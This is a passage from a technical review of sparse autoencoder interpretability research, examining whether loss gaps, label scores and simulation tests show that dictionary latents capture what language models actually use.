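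Adding latents may also help less than expected because an SAE may use them to divide a common feature more finely instead of representing rare features that it has missed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features with more than one dimension, such as the day of the week, which a model might represent as a point on a circle. An SAE can cover the circle with a few latents or with dozens, each covering a smaller arc, and every extra latent reduces the error a little.

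In their model, feature number $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature that gets $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$. The best way to distribute $N$ latents depends on the two exponents. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the error on each feature drops quickly, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

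$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for instance, ten times as many latents cover only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where just one feature improved slowly with more latents and every other feature needed a single latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries are in this regime. Some of their artificial examples suggest they are not. When the points varied in their distance from the center as well as in direction, extra latents stopped helping early. If real dictionaries are in this regime, the share of labeled latents in a selection test could rise while the dictionary discovers hardly anything new, because narrow slices of a familiar feature may be easy to label.

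### Training on the model's predictions

Ordinary SAE training penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues (2024) instead train the dictionary to preserve that output. They splice the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and adjust the dictionary to minimize the KL divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) between the altered model's next-token probabilities and the original ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. These dictionaries preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs while using fewer active latents, and their latents were about as interpretable.

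End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs through the language model. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary SAE brought the altered model's loss down to 2.60 nats after 59 hours. The end-to-end version reached the same loss in 37 hours and eventually reached 2.57 nats after 243 hours.

A cheaper compromise, which Karvonen proposed in 2025, is to train the dictionary normally and use the model's predictions only in a short final phase. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports that this can improve performance with a transcoder spliced in. McDougall and colleagues applied it to some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, with the objective

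$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}},$$

where MSE is the squared reconstruction error. The factor $\alpha$, which training treats as a constant at each step, puts the two terms on the same scale. The researcher then chooses $\beta$ to set their relative weight, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training.

End-to-end training changes what counts as a good explanation of the model, though not the model itself. Braun and colleagues themselves warned that the later layers might reach the right prediction in a different way than usual. Suppose a model normally recognizes a quotation from its style and source together, but a dictionary passes on only a strong signal for the final word. The loss gap would be small, yet we would learn little from the latents about how the model normally recognizes quotations. Keeping the reconstruction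 error in the objective, as McDougall and colleagues do, limits this problem, and so does Braun and colleagues' own variant, which also compares the activations at later layers. The smaller gap is a real gain in how well a model can perform on labeled latents, but anyone using them to explain the original model should also check that the activations in later layers remain close to the original ones.

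### Adapting the model to its dictionary

Chen and colleagues took the reverse approach and kept the dictionary fixed while adjusting the model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ in place and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0 x + ABx,$$

so that only a few percent as many numbers need training. The goal was again to match the original model's next-token probabilities with the dictionary spliced in. With just 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the loss gap for Gemma Scope dictionaries, with larger improvements in larger models.

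The Gemma Scope experiments adapted only the layers after the dictionary. These layers receive nothing but the reconstruction, so whatever performance they recovered must have come from information in the latents. Up to about half of the original gap therefore arose because the later layers were trained on real activations and work less well on slightly wrong ones, not because information was missing. The effect resembles the false information that Li and Janson call spoofing. An adapter on the single layer right after the dictionary achieved 88 percent of the improvement, so the correction needed seems fairly simple. The remaining gap may still overstate the missing information, because the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

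Adaptation had the largest effect when several dictionaries were used at once. With seven dictionaries in Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With three, it lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, which is below the unadapted model's loss with one. Here, layers before and between the dictionaries were also adapted, which changed the activations that the dictionaries receive.

Benchmark scores improved less. With its dictionary, Gemma 2 9B scored 64.2 percent on MMLU before adaptation and 65.7 percent after, while the original model without a dictionary scored 70.0 percent. Adaptation also increased the loss on 37 percent of tokens.

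Unlike a larger dictionary, adaptation changes the model being explained. The adapted model's latents describe the original only insofar as the two models work in the same way. Somewhat reassuringly, adaptation moved the activations after the dictionary slightly closer to those of the original model, and the average label score barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830. But this score comes from newly written labels, so it doesn't guarantee that an old label still fits its latent after the earlier layers have changed.

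Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If a company deployed the adapted model with its dictionary, the latents would describe the system that people actually use. But an auditor looking for hidden behavior in the original model could miss it, because the adapted copy might have lost that behavior or might produce it by other means. The two models differ even in ordinary use, since the adapted 9B model without the dictionary scored 68.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 70.0 percent for the original.

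## How much survives when only what the labels explain is kept?

Splicing in a full reconstruction keeps every latent, including those nobody can describe. An experimenter can test how useful the labels are by applying them either leniently or strictly.

In the selection test, a label only decides whether its latent keeps its true strength, and the wording of the label plays no further part. In the simulation test, the experimenter discards the encoder. A simulator, usually another language model, reads the text and the label and predicts a strength $s_i$ for each latent. The later layers then receive

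$$x' = b + \sum_i s_i d_i$$

in place of the original activation.

Gao and colleagues mention a case from earlier work on neurons that illustrates the difference between selection and simulation tests. The neuron fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. In a selection test the overly broad explanation does no harm because the neuron keeps its true values, so the test measures how much information the describable latents carry. In a simulation test the neuron would also fire at "bus stop" and pass false information to the later layers, so the result depends on how much information the descriptions themselves carry.

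### Deleting latents below a label score

No one appears to have deleted every latent whose label scores below a set threshold in a large language model and published the resulting loss. This is a little surprising, because the test is easy to run once the labels and scores exist.

Published results cover the two extremes, splicing (where every latent passes) and ablating the whole site (where none does). For GPT-4, performance under splicing corresponds to about 10 percent of the original training compute, and performance under ablation corresponds to practically none. A selection test on that dictionary would probably land between the two, but it could fall outside that range because deleting one of two latents that cancel each other can do more damage than deleting both.

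Label scores give a rough idea of how many latents a threshold would remove. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports scores for all the latents in two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, testing every label on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would remove about three quarters of the latents. If the remaining latents fire as often as the removed ones, a token with 32 active latents would keep about eight. The actual number depends on whether latents that fire often have better labels than those that fire rarely, which an average over latents doesn't show.

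Some researchers have done the reverse and removed the latents they could label. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines latents at layer 9 of GPT-2 that each respond to a particular name, using a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Ablating one of these latents lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 on prompts where the latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Ablating 15 together lowered the average lead from 3.71 to 3.33 and accuracy from 100 percent to 98.4 percent.

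Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does something similar in the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses directions that each correspond to one word in the model's vocabulary, found by measuring how an activation affects the model's chance of producing that word now or later. Around 25 are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the activations' variance. The researchers removed the ten strongest at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. Most predictions on ordinary text survived, as did scores on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy on questions that require two steps of silent reasoning fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version of this removal, and translation and summarization dropped well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

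Neither experiment can replace a selection test. A model may do well without its named parts because they matter little, or because other parts carry the same information. In the second case, the named parts might also be enough alone. Keeping only a tenth of the variance would probably ruin Sonnet 4.5's ability to write fluent text, but this is a guess.

### Token patterns in GPT-2 small

The simulation test has a better record. Gao and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with explanations that a program can apply mechanically. They chose these to measure precision (the share of predicted firings that are real) as well as recall (the share of real firings that the explanation predicts). Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have been extremely expensive, because a latent is inactive on nearly every token and GPT-4 would have had to check a great many tokens.

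They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023. It describes a latent as a collection of short token sequences, some with wildcards. For each latent, the program takes up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires and does the following:

1. It cuts tokens from the start of the passage until it has the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half the original strength or more.
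2. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
3. It inserts a padding token at the beginning, to check whether the latent depends on the absolute position in the text.

A latent might fire on the last word of "She told them to never ever stop". If "never ever stop" is the shortest ending that makes it fire, and the latent still fires with "ever" blanked out, the pattern becomes "never", any token, "stop". The program stores all the patterns for a latent in a tree, where each node has a predicted strength. Recall is measured on another 16 passages.

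These explanations vary widely in quality. One of the paper's two examples has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

Before putting the predictions into the model, the team multiplied each latent's predicted strength $s$ by a constant $c$. The best constant minimizes the average squared difference from the true strength $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(a - cs)^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[sa] + c^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2],$$

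and setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

They estimated this ratio on a set of training tokens. For example, suppose a pattern matches 1 percent of tokens and always predicts a strength of 1, while the latent is active on half of those tokens, with strength 4. Then $\mathbb{E}[sa]$ is 0.02, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ is 0.01, and $c$ is 2, so every match now predicts a strength of 2, half the latent's true strength when it is active. If the latent were active on only 6 percent of the matches, $c$ would be 0.24 and the latent would contribute very little. The rescaling therefore turns down latents with imprecise explanations without needing a threshold. It also guarantees that, on the training tokens, no latent's squared error is larger than if its predicted strength were always zero.

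The team then decoded the simulated latents at layer 8, so the later layers received a residual stream built only from token patterns, and measured the loss. The altered model did better than a bigram account of GPT-2, which predicts each token from only the one before it, so the explanations captured something about longer contexts.

This is a low standard for a language model, even an old one. Gao and colleagues say that Neuron to Graph can capture only very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm or the second half of an argument can't be reduced to a short list of token sequences, so the method would describe it badly even if its meaning were clear to a person.

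Larger dictionaries gave a lower loss in this test, and so did dictionaries with fewer active latents. Splicing shows the same effect of dictionary size but the opposite effect of sparsity. Allowing more latents per token makes the reconstruction more accurate, which helps when the latents' true activations are used. It also makes the latents harder to describe with token patterns, so the predictions get worse. A dictionary chosen for its small splicing gap could therefore do poorly when the activations have to be predicted from the labels.

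The simulation also corrects a flaw in counting how many latents have good explanations. A latent that fires on almost every token is trivially easy to explain if the explanation only has to predict whether it fires, and some of the least sparse dictionaries scored well for that reason. The simulation must also predict how strongly these latents fire, which varies from token to token.

### A layer of Pythia rewritten in English

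Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, made the same attempt with ordinary English labels. They trained a transcoder to replace the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model with 12 layers. It has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, and it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2,$$

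where $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a plain linear map from the layer's input to its output. Training used 8 billion tokens. They also trained an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, without the linear map.

An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence label for every latent. Llama 3 Instruct 8B then used a passage and a label to rate how strongly the last token should activate the latent, on a scale of about ten steps. The simulated activation was the average rating, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. Simulating one layer at one token in each of 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions. The other tokens didn't need to be simulated, so this test is easier than running the whole text on labels.

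The raw predictions were useless. Although the prompt told Llama that most tokens should have no relation to the label, it predicted high activations far too often, by several orders of magnitude. Paulo and Belrose therefore applied quantile normalization, which replaces each prediction with the true strength of the same rank:

$$\tilde{s} = F_{\text{true}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big).$$

Here $F_{\text{pred}}(s)$ is the share of the simulator's predictions for this latent that are no larger than $s$, and $F_{\text{true}}$ is the same function for the latent's true strengths. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1 percent of the predictions for it stay above zero, and the highest prediction becomes the latent's highest true strength. The order of the predictions doesn't change. After normalizing, the researchers applied TopK again so that no token had more than 32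 active latents.

They compared the resulting losses with those of Pythia's earlier checkpoints:

| Change to the model | Checkpoint with a similar loss, as a share of training data |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with true activations | about 25% |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated and normalized | 10–15% |
| Transcoder zeroed | about the same, perhaps slightly worse |
| Transcoder with all latents simulated, not normalized | barely trained |
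| SAE with true activations | about 10% |

For the SAE, too, simulating all the latents was only slightly better than treating them all as inactive. There was less performance to preserve, because the SAE reduced the model to 10 percent before any labels were used.

Paulo and Belrose also simulated only some of the latents and kept the true activations of the rest. Simulating the latents with the best label scores gave a slightly lower loss than zeroing an equally large part of the transcoder, at every size. Simulating randomly chosen latents gave a higher loss than zeroing, so an average label was worse than no information. Without normalization, simulating even 20 percent of the latents from their labels failed to preserve the model's performance.

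The runs that zero a fraction of the latents and leave the rest at their true values are the closest this literature has to a selection test. But the paper doesn't specify how the zeroed latents were chosen, and a selection test would have to zero the ones with the worst labels. For this transcoder, the results with all latents kept and with all of them zeroed suggest that any selection test would give a result between roughly 10 and 25 percent.

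These percentages are rough. The intact model's loss on the 10,000 passages was 3.19 ± 0.09 nats, and the checkpoints' losses on these passages didn't fall steadily during training, so a more exact match was impossible. For the SAE, the researchers used only 1,000 passages. Because a few tokens had enormous changes in loss, they reported the median absolute change instead of the average. That is reasonable for such data, but the absolute change counts an improvement on a token as damage, and the median differs from the average loss gap that other studies convert into compute.

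The normalization is probably the largest source of error. An average latent in this transcoder fires on 32 of every 32,768 tokens, or about one in 1,000. Among 10,000 passages it is active about ten times, so the part of the curve that determines which predictions stay above zero is fitted to about ten points, and to fewer for rare latents. With 1,000 passages it would be fitted to one, and the rewritten model did much worse when the researchers used only 1,000.

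One version did beat zeroing. In it, the researchers matched the predictions to the latents' true strengths on the same 10,000 passages used for evaluation, whereas their standard method used a separate sample of 10 million tokens. They expect that with 100,000 passages the two versions would converge and the standard method would also beat zeroing. This is plausible, but the better version used information that a real simulation wouldn't have, namely how often each latent fires in the test passages. For a latent that never fires in them, this information rules out every false positive.

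### Why 10 to 15 percent can mean almost nothing

A Pythia model with the sixth feedforward layer's replacement zeroed is already about as good as a checkpoint 10 to 15 percent of the way through training, because the other 11 layers are intact and so is the residual stream that carries their output past that layer. Only the improvement over this baseline can be attributed to the English labels, although the main result, read alone, seems to suggest that they preserved a tenth or more of the model's training.

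Suppose the fractions were 12 percent with the layer zeroed, 12.5 with simulated latents and 25 with true ones. The labels would then have recovered

$$\frac{12.5 - 12}{25 - 12} \approx 4\%$$

of what the latents contribute. The measurements are too coarse to show whether the real figure is 4 percent, 0 or 10.

The paper describes the baseline both as setting the layer's output to zero and as predicting that every latent is inactive. These aren't the same for this transcoder, because with no active latents it still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}x + b_2$, a linear approximation of the original layer. If the baseline kept this linear part, the simulated version tied with a fairly good approximation of the layer, and the tie is weaker evidence against the labels. If the baseline removed it, the simulated version only tied even with the linear part's help, so the simulated latents may have hurt performance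 overall.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Paulo and Belrose blame the poor result mainly on low specificity, the share of inactive cases that the simulator correctly calls inactive. On an average token, 32,736 of the 32,768 latents are inactive, and even a small error rate over so many produces a flood of false positives. The last column of this table assumes that the simulator recognizes 80 percent of the latents that are truly active:

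| Specificity | Inactive latents predicted active | Share of predicted latents that are truly active |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 327 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 44% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 89% |

The researchers measured a specificity of about 80 percent. At that level, the simulator wrongly marks roughly 6,500 latents as active, alongside at most 32 correct ones. TopK then keeps only 32 in total, and hardly any of these will be correct unless the simulator gives the correct latents distinctly higher values.

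Ordinary label scores hide this problem because they come from balanced tests, in which the latent fires in half of the examples. If a label lets the judge recognize 80 percent of the active examples and 80 percent of the inactive ones, it scores 0.80, which puts it among the best quarter in the SAEs described earlier. But if the latent fires on one token in 1,000 in running text, more than 99 percent of its predicted firings there would be false. The scores are still useful, since labels with higher scores were both more specific and better at catching true activations. However, the difference between 99 and 99.99 percent specificity matters greatly for a simulation and is too small to measure reliably with 100 inactive examples.

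Quantile normalization removes most of the false positives but causes the simulator to miss some true activations. It makes each simulated latent fire as often as the real one, so the number of remaining false positives equals the number of missed activations. The share $p$ of predicted firings that are right is therefore also the share of true firings that the simulator catches.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how high $p$ has to be. Suppose 32 latents are truly active, each has strength 1, and all the directions are perpendicular. Zeroing them all leaves a squared error of 32. A normalized simulation also activates 32 latents, of which $32p$ are right. It misses $32(1-p)$ and adds $32(1-p)$ wrong ones, for a squared error of

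$$64(1-p),$$

which is lower than 32 only if $p$ is above one half. A simulator that gets 30 percent right has an error of 44.8 and does worse than no simulator at all, even though it is hundreds of times better than chance.

If the experimenter instead shrinks all the predictions by a factor $c$, the error becomes $32(1 - 2pc + c^2)$. The best choice is $c = p$, which gives

$$32(1-p^2).$$

Gao and colleagues used this same rescaling for token patterns. At 30 percent it gives 29.1, a small improvement over zeroing, so the tie with zeroing doesn't imply that the English labels contain no information about the activations. Part of the problem may be that the normalization inserted its wrong guesses at full strength. Shrinking might help less with next-token loss than it does here with squared error, but testing this would take little extra work for anyone who already had the 327 million predictions.

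### Better labels and better simulators

No later study seems to have repeated the test with improved labels and beaten zero ablation. Work on labels has continued, but it has mostly aimed for better label scores.

Paulo and Belrose suggested writing labels from contrasting pairs of very similar latents, so that each label would have to state what distinguishes its latent from its neighbors. Delisle and Tan use such neighbors to test labels. Besides random inactive examples, their judge sees up to 50 on which the latent is inactive but one with a similar direction fires. This test is much closer to what a simulator has to get right. *SAGE* (2025) puts more work into writing the label, using GPT-5 agents that start with four candidate explanations for a latent and then design tests for them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free English with a structured language for describing patterns.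 The structured descriptions did as well as English ones with both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, which suggests that neither the format nor the size of the labeling model was limiting the scores.

A modern simulator would surely judge labels better than Llama 3 8B did, but it can't recover details that the label leaves out. If two latents both have the label "legal terms" but one fires on contracts and the other on criminal trials, even the best simulator will predict the same values for both.

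One way around this is to describe each activation afresh instead of using fixed labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs of text, and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. They trained the two together to make the reconstruction close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average activation would explain none.

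This avoids the false positives, because the first model sees the activation and doesn't have to judge 32,768 labels one by one. It is also an easier test than simulation from labels, because a fresh description can include whatever the describing model finds in the activation, whereas simulation has to predict the activation from a fixed label and the text the model is reading. Variance explained also doesn't measure how much the loss rises. In the residual stream, an error of 20 to 40 percent of the variance could easily raise the loss more than the dictionary errors that already reduce models to the performance of ones trained with a fraction of the compute.

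Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put text-derived vectors into a running model in one small experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They edited the text description of its activation to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the residual stream. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some completions were odd. This test changes one idea in an otherwise intact activation, so it is much less demanding than running the model on the description alone.

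A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a useful description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a system could meet its training goal by repeating the source text word for word. As reconstruction improved in their experiments, the descriptions first got better and then worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answers to math problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four released autoencoders against their source texts. For each autoencoder, the texts contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares vectors and doesn't check whether any claim is true.

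*Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a similar system that Chalnev built independently for Qwen3-8B. The reconstructed vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, so even if rescaled to the best length, they would miss about 36 percent of the originals' squared length. The descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but they lost information that the model had computed. On arithmetic problems of medium difficulty, a linear classifier could predict the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, while the descriptions mostly contained the same few numbers, such as 5, 10 and 12, regardless of the problem.

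Executable programs avoid the vagueness of English. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model examines an attention head's attention patterns and writes Python programs that reproduce them from the input text. The programs could replace a substantial fraction of heads in models up to Llama-3B without changing the models' behavior much. Attention heads aren't dictionary latents, but the result suggests that text-based explanations can replace parts of a model when they are precise enough. As with the feedforward layer in Pythia, it would help to know how much the behavior changes when the same heads are removed without a replacement.

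*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to check whether a model needs the replaced parts at all. For a task involving quotation marks, it replaces two attention heads in GPT-2 with programs that use only the identities and positions of tokens. After two attempts at further training, the altered model still didn't match the original's answers exactly. It did match them once the researchers fixed a bug and added training on the full model's output, and its general text prediction stayed within the limit they had set in advance. They then removed both programs together, and the model still gave the same answers.

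## Does a small loss gap show that the labels name what the model uses?

A small loss gap shows that the latents carry most of the information the later layers need. It doesn't show that the model treats each latent as a unit, because the later layers receive only the sum of the latents' contributions. Two dictionaries that produce the same sum have the same loss gap, even if they divide it into different latents.

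Suppose an activation is the sum of one vector for a text's language (English or French) and another for its tone (formal or casual). One dictionary has latents for English, French, formal and casual, and each token activates two of them. A second dictionary has latents for formal English, casual English, formal French and casual French, and each token activates one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their loss gaps are zero, and all eight latents are easy to label. If the later layers use language and tone separately, only the first dictionary's labels name what those layers use. Yet training would favor the second dictionary because it needs fewer active latents.

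### Dictionaries with random parts

If good scores were evidence that a dictionary had found the model's own features, a dictionary that had little chance to find them should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping parts of a dictionary at or near their random starting values. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines:

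- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which activations a latent responds to stay random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

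Label scores were close, averaging 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries of one common design and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Soft-frozen dictionaries raised the language model's loss about as little as fully trained dictionaries of the older ReLU design. The other two baselines did modestly worse.

The table gives three further scores. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most useful latent for a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing replaces some latents' values on a word like "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

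| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

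Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries, which somewhat overstates their results. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score, so the figure for concept detection comes from a frozen decoder and the one for causal editing from a soft-frozen one. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The editing scores outside layer 12 are little evidence about either the baselines or the fully trained dictionaries, because they all lie between 0.48 and 0.54 and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5.

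The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the rule allows the latent to move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent. This is correct if a latent has to point exactly along the feature, but a latent that leans strongly toward it may be good enough for these tests. With a minimum cosine of 0.95 the latent can still reach 0.31, and with a fully frozen decoder it can't move at all. Variance explained and causal editing both fall most sharply at that last step, which suggests that the small learned part does much of the work.

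The frozen encoder result is harder to dismiss, because its latents respond to random directions and many still get decent labels. An experiment with artificial data also supports the worry that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features behind them. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four dictionary designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

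### Dictionaries for untrained models

One can also randomize the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the vectors that represent individual tokens. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector at every token, so that even a repeated word got a different vector each time.

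Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each dictionary, and the team scored the labels with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For small models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

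A random network can produce latents that can be labeled because it still turns the same word into similar vectors each time. A latent can learn to detect "rabbit", and the label "the word rabbit" will then be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about rabbits. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things. In random models most latents were active on only one or a few tokens. The label score didn't reflect this difference. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result as valid but thought the labeling pipeline partly explained it.

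The loss gap doesn't have this particular weakness. A random model predicts text badly with or without a dictionary, so loss recovered is meaningful only for the trained model, as Heap and colleagues point out.

### Different runs, different latents

If a dictionary's latents are the model's own units, a second dictionary trained from a different random start should contain them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30 percent.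 After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the others.

Latents that recurred had better labels on average, but many that didn't recur also had good labels. One latent responded to definite articles and other words common in legal and formal writing, and its label scored 0.91. The latent paired with it in the second dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and its label scored 0.46. A researcher with only the second dictionary would probably never have listed the first latent.

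The largest study of this kind suggests the problem is milder, at least for GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The average chance of reappearing was 75 percent. Paulo and Belrose's comparable figure is 42 percent, though Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries on a different model. A much longer training run still left about 8 percent of latents unstable.

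These unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens on average compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and only about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token were unstable. Removing unstable latents raised the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their rarity. The labels of 38.9 percent of unstable latents mentioned a substring (a fragment of a word), compared with 11.3 percent for stable latents. Stable latents also had 4.5 times as many perfect label scores.

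The unstable latents almost never reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries could find the plane, but a plane can be divided into directions in many ways.

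Real concepts may allow a similar choice of dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can represent a continuous concept in two ways. A small group of latents can combine to give any point, or many latents can each cover part of the concept, as with the days of the week. For the time of day, this could mean two latents that nobody would call "morning", or a dozen with labels such as "around noon". Both dictionaries could have the same loss gap, although the first might add no names to the inventory and the second would add a dozen. A selection test would give them very different results, because it would delete the two unlabeled latents and keep the dozen labeled ones.

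In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that preserved behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features when the amount of training data changes either. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. One ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B recovered 99.3 percent of the loss with 5 million tokens and 99.5 percent with either 25 or 500 million. The share of latents that matched the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's strict test, behaved quite differently:

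| Training tokens | ReLU dictionary | BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

A high loss-recovered score is easy to reach in the residual stream, and going from 99.3 to 99.5 percent shrinks the remaining gap by more than a quarter. But the loss had almost stopped improving between 25 and 50 million tokens, while the latents were still changing. The match figures may also be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights.

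Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on less data converge on the same latents as the reference. One condition is that every best solution of the training problem uses the same set of directions. More data can't make this true. In the example of language and tone, more data would make both dictionaries more accurate but give no reason to prefer the one the model uses.

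### Unreliable scores

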